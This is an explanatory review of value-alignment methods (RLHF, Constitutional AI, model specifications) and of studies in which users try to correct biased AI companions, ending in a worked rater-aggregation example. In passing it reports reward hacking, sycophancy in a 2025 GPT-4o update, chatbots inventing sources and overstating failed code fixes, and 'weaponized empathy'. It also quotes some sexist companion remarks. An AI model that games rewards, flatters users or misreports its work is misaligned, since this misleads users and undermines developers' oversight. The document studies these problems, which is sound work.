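# Combining expert rules and user feedback in value alignment

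## Expert-driven and user-driven alignment, and the proposal to combine them

Value alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems act in accordance with human values. For a chatbot that runs on a large language model, a program trained on a huge body of writing to produce text, this includes telling the truth, declining to help with a crime and not insulting the user. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers and found that definitions of the term were diverse, often shallow and sometimes absent. They defined it as an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents that must turn abstract values into conduct in many different settings while different groups make conflicting demands.

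In expert-driven alignment, developers and specialists shape a model's behaviour through the principles, annotation guidelines and tests they set. In user-driven alignment, users identify outputs they find harmful, challenge them and try to correct them during ordinary use. Fan, Pei and colleagues (2025) introduced user-driven alignment in *User-Driven Value Alignment*, a study of AI companions, chatbots that play a lasting character such as a friend or partner. They also suggested that developers combine the two approaches, continually adding users' corrections, flags and ratings to the work that experts already do.

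### Principles first or judgements first

An older distinction separates top-down from bottom-up ways of giving a machine values. Wallach and Allen drew it in a 2009 book on machine ethics, and Gabriel and Ghazavi took it up in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021). A top-down designer chooses moral principles first and then builds a system to carry them out. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics are the classic example. A bottom-up designer lets the system learn from human behaviour, or from feedback that rewards good conduct, without writing down a complete moral framework.

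Anyone can read top-down rules, and experts can write them to target particular wrongs such as killing or stealing. But rules conflict, and settling a conflict requires a further rule. The designer also has to get the moral framework right at the start, relying either on personal convictions that may be mistaken or on public principles that are hard to find. Bottom-up learning avoids that choice, but even when the system behaves well, it is hard to tell what it has learned. The system also absorbs whatever views its teachers hold. The Moral Machine experiment, which collected the intuitions of millions of people about moral trade-offs for self-driving cars, found a preference for saving more lives over fewer, but also a tendency in poorer countries to give more weight to the lives of high-status people. A system that learned from those answers would learn that bias too.

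*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) adds a hybrid category for methods that balance norms learned from people against guiding principles. The large developers' training methods mostly fit that description. None of these labels settles who decides, since a company can pick the people whose judgements the machine will learn from just as it can pick the principles. Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) argues that the central challenge is to find fair processes for determining which values to encode, rather than to identify the true moral theory.

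### How developers train on judgements and on principles

The best-known way of learning from judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the version OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers started from GPT-3, which could continue a text but often failed to do what a user wanted. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the researchers trained the model further on these answers.

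To collect feedback, the researchers next had the model write several responses to a prompt and a contractor rank four to nine of them. Each ranking breaks down into preference pairs, which are two responses to the same prompt with one marked as better, so nine ranked responses give 36 pairs. The researchers used rankings on about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a separate model that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a number predicting how a contractor would judge the response. In the last step, the chatbot answered prompts, the reward model scored the answers without a person reading them, and an algorithm adjusted the chatbot's weights (the internal numbers that determine what it writes) to make high-scoring answers more likely.

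The reward model only approximates the contractors' judgement, so a chatbot that trains against it for long enough can find answers that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. To limit this, the OpenAI team subtracted a penalty from the reward that grew as the chatbot's word choices drifted from those of the model before reinforcement learning. When the team raised the penalty, the chatbot's reward dropped significantly, so a developer who wants feedback to change behaviour has to allow some drift.

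Constitutional AI replaces some of the human judgement with written principles. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started with an assistant that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful, and gave it prompts that crowdworkers had written to draw out harmful answers. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. The researchers then told the same model to identify anything in its answer that was, for example, harmful, racist, sexist or illegal, and to rewrite the answer without it. They repeated these steps with principles drawn at random from a short list, then fine-tuned the original model on the final versions.

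A reinforcement learning stage followed, much like RLHF except for the source of the judgements. The assistant produced two responses to each harmful prompt, and a language model picked the one that better satisfied a given principle. The reward model learned about harm from these pairs and about helpfulness from pairs judged by human annotators. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones that had learned about harm from human labels. The method also makes the standard of harmlessness easy to change, since a developer can rewrite a sentence instead of commissioning new labels. Bai and colleagues used only about ten principles and admitted to having chosen them in a "fairly ad hoc" way. They thought a larger set of stakeholders should redo the selection.

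Lists like that one have since grown into specifications, documents of principles that a developer trains and tests its models against, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends its Claude models to have. According to Anthropic, Claude uses the text to generate practice conversations, suitable responses and rankings of responses for training later versions.

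RLHF can be classed as expert-driven alignment because researchers guide the judgements used in training, although hired contractors make those judgements and nobody writes the values down in full. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the contractors were chosen partly for agreeing with the researchers on a trial task. They followed instructions the researchers had written and took hard cases to them in a shared chat room. The researchers also decided to put helpfulness first during training, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Users of OpenAI's trial interface supplied many of the prompts, at most 200 each, but none of the judgements, so the contractors had to guess what the users meant. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to "our preferences" as well as to those of the contractors.

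Annotators' own judgements do affect the result. The OpenAI contractors agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time. Anthropic's crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful prompts, so an earlier assistant could get stuck being evasive for the rest of a conversation. Bai and colleagues responded by telling the crowdworkers who compared their later models to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses, which shows that control lay with the developers.

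### The proposal of Fan and colleagues

Fan and colleagues presented their study in 2025 at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. They analysed 77 complaints on social media and interviewed 20 experienced users who had tried to talk their AI companions out of discriminatory remarks. They propose combining the two kinds of alignment in one paragraph of their discussion. Experts would provide the foundation, and users would then keep making adjustments to suit their own situation. When a user flags harmful behaviour or suggests an improvement, the developer would use that feedback to optimise the model, and the system would regularly update "personalized knowledge bases" to reflect the values of different users. The researchers don't specify what such a knowledge base holds. They probably mean a store of one user's facts, preferences and corrections that the system consults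 when it answers that user, as they later mention a user-specific database of good and bad interactions.

Through an expert-to-user channel, developers would suggest correction strategies and point out where they most need users' input. Through a user-to-expert channel, users would give feedback using structured forms or interactive tools that sort and prioritise it so that experts can act on it. The design of these tools is still unsettled. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) calls the question of how people can give AI systems high-quality feedback underexplored, particularly where interfaces are concerned. Participants in *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026) sketched some possible controls, including labels for marking a reply valid or invalid and sliders for trading one value off against another. One participant wanted a button that told the model to shut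 up, which would give developers very little information.

The case for combining the approaches is that each has weaknesses. Experts cannot foresee every conversation, and testing a finished model does not fill the gap. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) points out that a model's match with a population's opinions does not establish how any one user experiences its alignment with their own values. Users see failures as they happen, but the interviewees often could not make their corrections last. Some users also deliberately try to teach chatbots to be abusive. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that central control has an advantage here, because the public can hold a platform that keeps strict oversight accountable.

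This proposal is a design implication, which in that field means advice to designers that researchers draw from their findings. Fan and colleagues neither built nor tested the combined system. They acknowledge that even for the correction strategies users had already tried, their only evidence was users' own reports of short-term success. They also raise objections to the proposal. A company could use it to shift its duty to reduce bias onto the people the bias hurts, and those with the most technical knowledge or emotional stamina would do most of the correcting. They add that the right response to a harmful system may sometimes be to limit it or shut it down, even if its users are willing to repair it.

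They fault RLHF for reducing users to suppliers of data with no control over how it is used, but they do not discuss that, under their own proposal, a user who fills in a structured form for the experts is in much the same position. Only the personalised knowledge base would give the user's correction a direct effect. Their paragraph also leaves open who prevails when a user's correction contradicts the experts' foundation.

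### Where a single flag can go

Fan and colleagues quote a woman's complaint on Reddit about an AI companion. When she asked it to listen to her, it replied, "I don't have to listen to anything you say. You're just a woman." If she flagged the remark and wrote that it was sexist, she would be giving explicit feedback, which is a deliberate judgement by a user. If she only asked for a new reply, the company could still infer a judgement from her behaviour, which is implicit feedback. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2025) classifies accepting or rejecting an answer as implicit feedback. Her flag could end up in any of four places, or several at once, and the consequences would differ considerably depending on where it went.

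The nearest place to store the user's correction is her own knowledge base. The system saves a note that she objects to remarks belittling women and consults it before later replies. The correction can work from the next message because it requires no training, and she can reverse it by deleting the note, provided that the company lets her see it. But it applies only to her account, so the next woman to try that companion may well get the same insult. One interviewee, who had coaxed a companion into gentler habits over many conversations, expected the discriminatory statements to come back with a new account. Notes can also go stale. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models an assistant that relies on an outdated picture of its user's values and so pulls the user back towards them, which is one reason the word "regularly" in the proposal matters.

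Adding the flag to a training set affects more users. The developer turns the flag into a preference pair by setting the insulting reply against a better one, perhaps one the user rewrote herself. Direct Preference Optimization can adjust a chatbot from such pairs without a separate reward model. Everyone who talks to the retrained chatbot then gets the new behaviour, whether they want it or not, though a single pair among tens of thousands will hardly have an effect unless many users flag the same kind of thing. The change also takes time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and at that rate a flag could wait a couple of months for the next one. Undoing the change is awkward, because deleting the pair from the training set doesn't reverse its effect on the model's weights. The dependable remedies are to train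 again without the pair or to return to an earlier version of the whole model, which also removes every other improvement in the update.

Training a reward model on the flag changes how answers are graded. A reward model trained on users' own reactions instead of annotators' judgements is called a user-signal model. It scores every answer in the next round of reinforcement learning, including answers to prompts that nobody has ever flagged. This is useful because no one can list all possible insults in advance, but it is also risky because the model may generalise the wrong lesson. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) points out that a preference does not determine the principle behind it, since people can prefer one response for several unrelated or even conflicting reasons. A bare thumbs-down on the companion's remark might mean that it was sexist, rude or out of character. The line that the woman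 typed would show which one she meant, if the training used it.

As with a training set, the result reaches everyone who uses the updated chatbot, but only at the next release. An episode in April 2025 shows how quickly a company can reverse such a change. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had been trained with thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward signal. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests). The update had looked good in an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to different versions of a product and compares the results. OpenAI completed the release on a Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before every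 conversation, as a stopgap. On Monday they began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A company can therefore undo this kind of change within days, at least if it has kept the old model and the fault is obvious.

The flag can also send the experts back to their written specification. They would first have to check whether it has a gap, and for this remark it probably does not. In 2022, the critique instruction in *Constitutional AI* already named sexist content, and OpenAI's contractors were marking responses that denigrated a protected class. If a chatbot breaks an existing rule, rewording the rule will do little, but more training might help a lot. The case is harder when the user has asked for a chauvinist. One of the interviewees disliked offensive remarks in general but found some prejudice fitting, even interesting, in a companion playing a playboy. Experts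 writing rules in advance could easily miss that. *Beyond Preferences* distinguishes general principles, which arise from anticipated concerns, from contextual ones, which arise from actual interaction with a model. Flags collected from role-play would be useful for writing contextual principles.

Revising the specification has the widest reach because it affects every model the developer trains on the text. Claude's constitution covers mainline, general-access models, though some specialised ones do not fully fit it. Revision is also likely to be the slowest route, because people have to spot a pattern, agree on new wording and then retrain. Anthropic calls its constitution "a living document" and consulted outside experts on it. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company surveyed more than 1,000 people, compared their views with its Model Spec and adopted some changes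 where the two differed. A developer could restore the old wording in a minute, and anyone who had kept a copy could see that it had done so, but the chatbot would keep following the new wording until the developer retrained it or brought back an older version.

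## Interviews and field probes: how users correct AI companions

Of the 20 AI companion users whom Fan and colleagues interviewed, eleven had tried to reason with the companion and nine had flagged an offensive reply by giving it a low rating. Others had rewritten the companion's lines, edited its personality or lost their temper with it. Any scheme that adds users' corrections to experts' rules has to start from these habits, most of which produce nothing that an expert would ordinarily see.

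### Who the users were and what they thought was wrong

Two researchers collected the study's 77 complaints from seven social media platforms, including Reddit, TikTok and Xiaohongshu, choosing posts that gave enough detail and had started a discussion. Misogyny came up in 48 posts and bias against LGBTQ+ people in 30, while others concerned appearance, disability, race or poverty. The researchers chose posts for variety and detail, so the counts don't measure how often companions make each kind of remark.

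They then wrote to people who had posted such complaints and had tried to correct the companion. To take part, users needed more than six months' experience and at least five hours of use a week. The 20 participants were aged 18 to 38 and came from six countries. In a video interview of one to two hours, each described the original incident, then returned to the companion involved and tried to correct it while thinking aloud. Afterwards they looked for a new character likely to say something discriminatory and tried again. The researchers could therefore watch some corrections as they happened, but they did not track the companions in the following weeks.

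This way of recruiting leaves out anyone who quit after an insult. The people who stayed often had strong reasons to. One interviewee wrote love letters to her companion almost daily and had held a virtual wedding with it. Another knew that deleting the conversation would solve the problem but couldn't part with the memories in it. Their persistence may be unusual, so developers should not expect the average user to put in the same effort.

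Interviewees explained the companions' offensive remarks in three ways. All 20 at times saw the companion as a baby that picks up bad habits from the people who talk to it. Seventeen also saw it as a machine that reproduces whatever its training data and designers put into it. Eleven saw it as a cosplayer expressing the prejudices of the character it was playing. One user, whose companion played a figure from Chinese history, wasn't sure whether to teach an ancient man about gender equality.

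Each way of seeing the companion suggests someone different to blame: the developers if it is a machine, other users if it is a baby, and the character's writer if it is a cosplayer. On these platforms, that writer may well be another user. Fan and colleagues match the machine view with technical fixes, the baby view with argument, and the cosplayer view with changes to the character, but they add that users did not always choose the matching remedy.

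Nobody compared these folk theories with how the platforms work, and the theory that a companion is like a baby is the most doubtful. Several interviewees feared that abusive users were teaching companions insults that would come out in conversations with strangers. That could happen if a platform retrains its model on users' chats. But the interviewee who expected a companion's gentler habits to vanish with a new account assumed that what a user teaches a companion stays in that user's account. If so, the insults should not reach strangers.

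### Seven ways of correcting a companion

A chatbot's reply depends on its weights and on the text it receives, which for a companion includes a description of the character and the conversation so far. Six of the seven strategies that Fan and colleagues identified change that text, and only the seventh, giving low ratings, could plausibly change the weights. This difference explains much of what users said about how well each strategy worked.

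The simplest edits are to the conversation itself. Some companion apps let users regenerate a reply, rewrite it by hand, or backtrack, which deletes everything after a chosen point. Six interviewees had backtracked, and six had regenerated or rewritten replies, sometimes to make the companion apologize. A rewritten reply gives the model a good example to imitate, and one user thought the companion gradually picked up the politer style. But users generally found these fixes temporary. One said that without further teaching, you have to backtrack again next time. Backtracking also deletes everything else that happened after the chosen point, and one woman likened it to making a boyfriend forget several months because of something he had said in anger.

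Eight interviewees had changed the character's settings (its personality, backstory or sample dialogue). One reported fewer discriminatory remarks after adding lines about politeness and respect for women. Another pointed out that the old conversation could still influence the companion, which makes sense because the earlier insults remain in the text the model continues.

Other users borrowed conventions from online role-playing. They marked a message "out of character" to address the other player instead of the character, or added a hint in brackets describing how the character should react, for example by starting to realise its mistake. Companions usually answered out-of-character messages with a quick apology, but one interviewee thought that only the AI behind the character had apologised and that the character was as biased as before.

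The remaining text-based strategies are forms of argument. Eleven interviewees had reasoned with the companion, often as a parent or teacher would, six had used gentle persuasion, and seven had expressed anger. They generally expected the effects of reasoning and gentle persuasion to last longest. One said that teaching usually stayed effective for a long time if the user was patient. Anger was less reliable and harder on users. Two users argued for hours without changing the companion's attitude, which left one of them mentally and physically exhausted. A third won the argument but was still indignant afterwards.

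Fan and colleagues draw on theories of child development and the human habit of mimicking a conversation partner to explain why patience might help. A simpler explanation is that as a conversation gets longer, the user's words make up more of the text the model is continuing, and the opening description makes up less. One interviewee described this, estimating that the user's share of influence had risen from 20 to 80 per cent. The figures were a guess, but the idea would explain both the slow improvement and its loss when someone starts over.

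Low ratings are different because the user cannot see their effect. Nine interviewees gave them, often with a written reason. One wanted the developers to know about the problem, and thought that a single rating might achieve little but that many could make the AI less offensive. Another wanted to improve the companion for everyone else. Fan and colleagues say that a low rating causes the model to adjust its parameters, which makes similar sentences less likely. A platform could use ratings that way, as OpenAI did with thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, but the researchers did not check whether these companion platforms do. One interviewee had complained many times and saw no sign that anyone was listening.

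So nobody in the study could confirm the results of the strategy with the best chance of helping other users. That strategy also conveyed the least information. A user who spends an hour telling a companion why a remark was sexist has written a detailed criticism, but it stays in the chat log, while the company's feedback system may receive only a one-star rating. Developers could search the logs for such arguments, but they would have to separate sincere objections from quarrels that people were acting out for fun.

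### Minion: suggested replies in the middle of a conflict

*How Do Users Negotiate Harmful Value Conflicts with AI Companions?* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2024, revised 2026) followed users through live conversations. Six of the seven researchers had also worked on the interview study. The team built Minion, a browser extension that adds a help button to two companion platforms, Character.AI and Talkie. When a user presses the button, Minion sends the character's description and the conversation so far to GPT-4o, which drafts four possible replies, each using a different strategy. The user sees the replies in random order, without the strategies' names, and can send one, adapt it or write something else.

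Xiao and colleagues call Minion a technology probe, a simple working tool that researchers give to people mainly to see what they do with it rather than to measure how well it works.

To find realistic conflicts, the researchers collected 146 complaints posted on six social media platforms between January 2023 and August 2024. They kept only posts whose writers described the exchange as distressing or unacceptable, and excluded quarrels that people had enjoyed as role-play, even if the language was nasty. They then sorted the posts by the value at stake, using Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory of ten basic values. Universalism, which includes tolerance and concern for everyone's welfare, accounted for 37 posts, conformity (restraint in keeping with social norms) for 25 and power for 23. From the complaints they built 40 companions, each with a conflict written into its opening, such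 as a boyfriend who objects to his girlfriend's short skirt.

Twenty-two people used Minion with these companions for a week and were paid two dollars a task. Twelve of them used companion apps only about once a week, so they were probably less attached than the people in the interview study. The researchers assigned the characters that participants argued with and set a goal for each task, such as making the boyfriend accept the skirt and apologise for what he had said. Participants counted a conflict as resolved when they judged that the companion had changed its behaviour, apologised and shown respect for their values, and that they had given up none of those values themselves. They completed 274 tasks, 16 of which left the conflict unresolved.

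That is a success rate of 94 per cent, but Xiao and colleagues say it should not count as evidence that Minion can solve such conflicts. Nobody attempted the same tasks without Minion for comparison. The researchers had also told participants what to get from the companion, and the score would not have changed if the companion had repeated an insult the next day. The figure may mostly reflect how readily companions give in when a user persists.

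Some users also won by changing the story more than the values in it. When a princess ordered one participant to kneel, the participant invented a rank that allowed its holder to stand, and the princess agreed at once. Neither of them challenged the idea that people of lower rank should kneel. In a similar case from the interviews, a character rejected a user for being poor, then declared her love after he wrote that, years later, he had become a billionaire.

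Four of Minion's eight strategies came from research on settling disputes between people, and the other four came from the practices of companion users and role-players.

| Strategy | Source | What the suggested reply does | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Dispute research | Offers a concrete step or compromise | 177 |
| Interests | Dispute research | Looks for common ground between both sides' concerns | 136 |
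| Rights | Dispute research | Appeals to a rule or an earlier agreement | 114 |
| Power | Dispute research | Makes a threat or gives an ultimatum | 62 |
| Reason and preach | User practice | Explains why the remark is wrong | 198 |
| Gentle persuasion | User practice | Expresses hurt calmly and asks for care | 118 |
| Anger expression | User practice | Voices offence and demands better treatment | 73 |
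| Out of character | User practice | Steps outside the story to object | 41 |

Participants selected strategies from dispute research 489 times and strategies from users 430 times, but these totals don't show that the expert strategies were better. Minion offered four of the eight strategies at random each time, and the counts aren't adjusted for how often each one appeared or which alternatives appeared with it. The counts also reflect what participants chose to send, not what worked, and the study gives no success rate for each strategy. Such a rate would be hard to calculate because the average task took about 12 exchanges and only three or four of the user's messages drew on Minion, so the messages people wrote themselves could have contributed as much to resolving a conflict.

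The differences within each group are much larger than the difference between the groups. Participants chose proposals nearly three times as often as threats, and explanations nearly five times as often as out-of-character messages. Xiao and colleagues cautiously interpret this as a sign that people first treat a harmful conflict as something to talk through. They also found that the less popular strategies were useful in some situations. Participants described stepping out of character as particularly effective when a companion became aggressive. One participant, whom a character had called blind after a collision, did this to calm the exchange, then asked for and received an apology.

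In ten of the 16 unresolved tasks, the companion persisted in its prejudice or its attempts at control. Five of these involved contempt for the poor. In three other tasks, the companion's output broke down, and in one of these it kept repeating the same few phrases. In two more, the platform blocked the companion's replies just as the user was trying to settle the matter. In the last task, the participant gave up because the character had admitted to cheating and she saw no point in staying with him.

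Participants found it fairly easy to bargain with AI characters over horror films, clothes or junk food. It was much harder to change the mind of a character playing a parent who would not accept a gay child. One participant struggled even after writing in brackets that six months and then a year had passed, to show the character their persistence. Drawing on conflict research, Xiao and colleagues explain that people can trade interests, but that conceding a moral commitment touches their identity. Another reason they mention is that the character's description included an instruction to hold that view. The user is therefore arguing against text that somebody else wrote, and that writer or the platform hosting the character could remove the prejudice far more easily.

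### Corrections outside companionship

*Co-Constructing Alignment* gives some idea of how much of this depends on affection for the chatbot. The researchers recruited 12 people through their own academic networks, all of whom used language models as research assistants. Participants first kept a diary of replies that did not fit the situation, recording what they had asked, what they got, what they did about it and how it ended. In four workshops of about three hours each, small groups then discussed what had been at stake and used pictures and interface parts to design ways of responding.

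Their complaints were mostly about work. The models invented sources and described failed code fixes as bulletproof. A broad request for publications on movements against slavery returned mostly American material. More worryingly, one reply suggested that a study of lived experience would fall short if it left out people in the middle of a mental health crisis. Participants found correcting the models tiresome, even though no feelings for a companion were involved. Most reworded their prompts, and one tried angry wording. Another spent longer prompting for a figure than it would have taken to draw it. One participant knew no prompting tricks and didn't want to learn any.

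The researchers grouped what participants wanted to do into four roles. A calibrator adjusts the model's behaviour, while a sensemaker tries to understand how it interprets the world, perhaps with a map showing which countries an answer draws on. A community steward shares good practice with other users. A boundary setter decides when not to use the model at all, and one participant proposed a daily limit to encourage this. Treating withdrawal as a form of alignment is unusual, and it reveals a weakness in feedback systems, because someone who decides that a chatbot is the wrong tool for sensitive research leaves no flag or rating to explain why.

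The workshops collected participants' wishes for controls, but no one built them. Several proposals were vague about what a slider or button would do, and the researchers warn that controls with no mechanism for steering the model risk being only for show. They suggest that user choices could feed into a system prompt or adjust the model while it runs. This would give users an effect they could see, which the low ratings in the companion study did not.

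A system can also reduce the work of correction by inferring a user's values from ordinary conversation. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) examined how people react when an AI shows them the values it has inferred. Twenty participants in their twenties chatted with Day, a chatbot running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, for roughly a month, sending an average of 159 messages each about their daily lives. In a two-hour interview, they then examined what the AI had made of these conversations.

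The researchers' method, the Value-Alignment Perception Toolkit (VAPT), has three parts. Participants first saw a map of topics that the AI had extracted from their chats, with a record of the evidence. They then read the AI's answers, written in their voice, to questions about topics such as wealth, love and the conflict between community and individual freedom. Finally, they compared their own answers to a 57-item questionnaire on Schwartz's values with the AI's answers, and read the AI's reasons.

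Thirteen of the 20 participants came away convinced that AI can understand human values. But when they compared two charts of their values without knowing which was which, 15 preferred the one based on their own answers to the one based on the AI's. The AI's answers agreed moderately with theirs overall, but it tended to overestimate how much they valued self-direction and underestimate how much they valued tradition. Participants liked some of the connections it found, but objected when it made too much of a passing remark, missed a cultural nuance or relied on stereotypes. They were most willing to accept its imitation of them when the strength of its wording matched how strongly they would have made the point.

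Many people were evidently willing to believe that the AI understood values in general, but thought its portrait of them was worse than their own. This is a problem for any system that adapts to inferred values, because a user who trusts it may stop checking the details. Yun and colleagues warn that people may rely too heavily on the AI's explanations, and also warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a chatbot uses its apparent understanding to deceive or misdirect someone. Inferring values could spare users some arguments, but they would have to check the inferred profile instead. The participants did this in a paid interview with the evidence in front of them, and few people are likely to take that much trouble at home.

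### Who should do the work

Users value having some control. Minion's participants liked that it acted only when they pressed the button, and one said she disliked pop-ups that appeared without her permission to report that the AI had broken the rules. The complaints that Xiao and colleagues collected included many about filters, deleted messages and forced resets. In a long relationship with a companion, a reset can erase the shared history along with the offending behaviour. Giving users no control over correction would therefore cause other complaints.

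But exercising that control is tiring. Participants often had to restate the same boundary several times in one conversation before the companion acknowledged it. Minion helped them find words, but they still had to judge whether a suggestion fitted, adapt it and keep going. One heavy user noticed he had begun to imitate Minion's phrases and joked that two AIs seemed to be talking to each other. Another participant was disturbed to find herself behaving manipulatively, quite unlike how she behaved in her own relationships.

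Xiao and colleagues argue that this makes repair "unilateral safety work", in which the user goes through the steps of reconciling but does all the work of keeping the conversation safe. Settling a quarrel with another person is worthwhile, they reason, because both people risk something if they behave badly, both remember what they agreed, and the one who did wrong can take responsibility. A companion holds no grudge, so a user who threatens it risks little. It may also forget or override a boundary, and it can apologize on request without anyone becoming accountable for the harm.

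The logs and interviews show people repeating boundaries and obtaining apologies on demand, but not how well companions remember an agreement over weeks, because each task ended once the participant judged the conflict resolved or gave up. The best evidence about memory is still the reports of recurring insults in the interview study. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not observe how platforms make decisions, and they present their view of who should be responsible as an argument that goes beyond their findings.

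On that view, tools that help users negotiate suit ordinary disagreements, such as those over hobbies, as long as the help is optional and working through the disagreement has some value for the user. Negotiation should not be the main safeguard when a companion attacks someone's identity or dignity, or when its character description or the platform's policy rules out any real concession. Platforms should prevent, detect and redress those harms. The researchers worry that a tool like Minion, which they invented, could make the extra work seem normal, and they do not recommend it as a product.

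Platforms cannot always recognise such harms by themselves. In this study a conflict was harmful if the user experienced it as harmful, and the researchers excluded aggressive role-play that people had enjoyed, so the same sentence could be harmful to one user and not to another. A rule strict enough to remove every bigoted character would also remove the playboy whose prejudices one of Fan and colleagues' interviewees found fitting, while a looser rule would leave other people to deal with insults they never wanted. Xiao and colleagues suggest giving users a clear way to mark an exchange as no longer playful, which the system would have to respect from then on. This would combine the two kinds of alignment in a modest way. The user would tell the platform that the exchange had stopped being playful, and safeguards designed by experts would then take effect without the user having to spend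 an hour persuading the companion.

The two companion studies give somewhat different advice. Fan and colleagues want platforms to explain the available remedies so that users can restore the relationship instead of abandoning the app in frustration. Xiao and colleagues also count leaving as a success and want the option to end a conversation to be as visible as the option to repair it. Their advice seems better suited to users who have already argued for hours. But it conflicts with the interests of companies that depend on keeping users, so developers may be slower to adopt it.

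Fan and colleagues address the problem of labour mainly by arguing that participation must be voluntary and put users' well-being first. They worry that long exposure to biased companions could make people used to the bias, and they recommend borrowing forms of support from content moderation, where workers face similar strain. *Co-Constructing Alignment* also treats participation as optional. It recommends asking for users' input when the stakes are high or something has clearly gone wrong, and it leaves designers and developers responsible for the harms and biases of their systems.

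Voluntary participation protects people who don't want the work of correcting an AI companion, but it doesn't address the uneven turnout that Fan and colleagues feared. A developer that trains on the resulting corrections will learn mostly about the users who made them, and would have to find another way to ask everyone else what they think.

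## Surveys and public consultations: whose values reach the experts

Consulting the public usually means paying a sample of people to rate a chatbot's replies or vote on its rules. Someone has to choose whom to invite (sampling) and how to combine conflicting answers (aggregation). These two choices do much to determine whose values the experts see in the results.

Consulting a wider range of people helps only if the task lets them disagree. Stanford HAI's *The Challenge of Aligning AI ChatBots* (2024) describes research by Michael Ryan, William Held and Diyi Yang, who found that alignment had unintentionally steered many language models towards Western values. But the annotators often come from Southeast Asia, according to Ryan, who suspected a bias somewhere in the annotation process that the team had not yet investigated. The instructions may be partly responsible, because annotators who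 follow a developer's guidelines, as OpenAI's contractors did, may pass on the guidelines' values more than their own.

### Sixty raters against forty

Suppose a developer asks 100 people to rate an AI companion's remark about women on a five-point scale, from 1 for harmless to 5 for seriously harmful. Sixty people rate it 1 and 40 rate it 5.

Majority vote sets the training target to 1 and discards the 40 objections, so the model learns what it would have learned if none of the 100 raters had objected.

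If 60 people answer 1 and 40 answer 5 on a five-point scale, the average is (60 × 1 + 40 × 5) / 100 = 2.6. A developer who rounds to the nearest point would set the target at 3, the middle of the scale, which nobody chose. The average does indicate a problem, but the developer can't tell from it whether people are bitterly split or generally uneasy, because 60 threes and 40 twos also average 2.6.

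To preserve the disagreement, the developer keeps all 100 ratings as separate training examples, or records the shares as 0.6 and 0.4. What a chatbot then learns depends on the training method. Take Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which adjusts a chatbot from preference pairs, and suppose that each rater also compared the remark with a blander reply. The 60 preferred the remark and the 40 preferred the blander reply. Let *d* stand for how far training has raised the log-odds of the remark over the blander reply. In DPO's simplest form, the average loss, which training tries to make small, is

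−0.6 log σ(*d*) − 0.4 log σ(−*d*), where σ(*d*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)).

This loss is lowest when σ(*d*) = 0.6, which makes *d* about 0.41, so training multiplies the odds of the remark by about 1.5. After a majority vote, every pair favours the remark and the loss becomes −log σ(*d*), which keeps falling as *d* grows, so the data put no limit on how far training raises those odds.

Preserving the disagreement therefore reduces the majority's advantage but doesn't reverse it, so the 40 objectors still get a chatbot that is more likely to make the remark. The pairs also don't record how strongly raters feel, so a devastating insult counts the same as a slightly dull joke. A developer who thinks serious harm to 40 people outweighs mild amusement for 60 has to add that judgement, perhaps as a rule against any remark that more than a quarter of raters call seriously harmful. The ratings don't show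 whether a quarter is the right threshold.

The result also depends on who is invited. If the 60 were all men and the 40 all women, a panel of 40 men and 60 women would reverse the majority vote. The average would rise to 3.4, which still rounds to 3.

Even if the training data preserves a disagreement between two groups, the developer still uses it to train one chatbot. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) cites evidence that training against a single reward model, as in RLHF, tends to make outputs more uniform. A developer could give each group different settings, but someone would still have to set the limits that apply to everyone.

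### How groups of raters differ

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) set out to help answer the question of how to balance expert-driven and user-driven signals. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, a site that supplies paid research participants. Each person rated five replies to prompts about gender. One prompt asked why Australian women were so aggressive and stupid, and the reply said that they had only been taught to be housewives. The replies came from an open model without safety filtering, which was sometimes instructed to answer as a believer in patriarchy or as an empathetic person.

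Participants used a five-point scale to say how far they agreed that each reply was toxic, stereotyped, helpful, sensitive and emotionally aware, which produced 27,375 ratings. About three people rated each reply, and in 85 per cent of cases their answers differed. About a fifth of the time, a rater who considered a reply emotionally aware also considered it toxic.

The study's abstract reports that men rated replies 18 per cent less toxic than women did. This figure is easy to misread because it comes from an odds ratio. With other characteristics held constant, the odds that a man gave a higher toxicity rating were 18 per cent lower than a woman's. If a woman had an even chance of calling a reply toxic, a man's chance would be about 45 per cent. If a White participant had an even chance of calling a reply emotionally aware, a Black participant's chance would be about 59 per cent. If a liberal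 had an even chance of calling it emotionally aware, a conservative's chance would be about 56 per cent.

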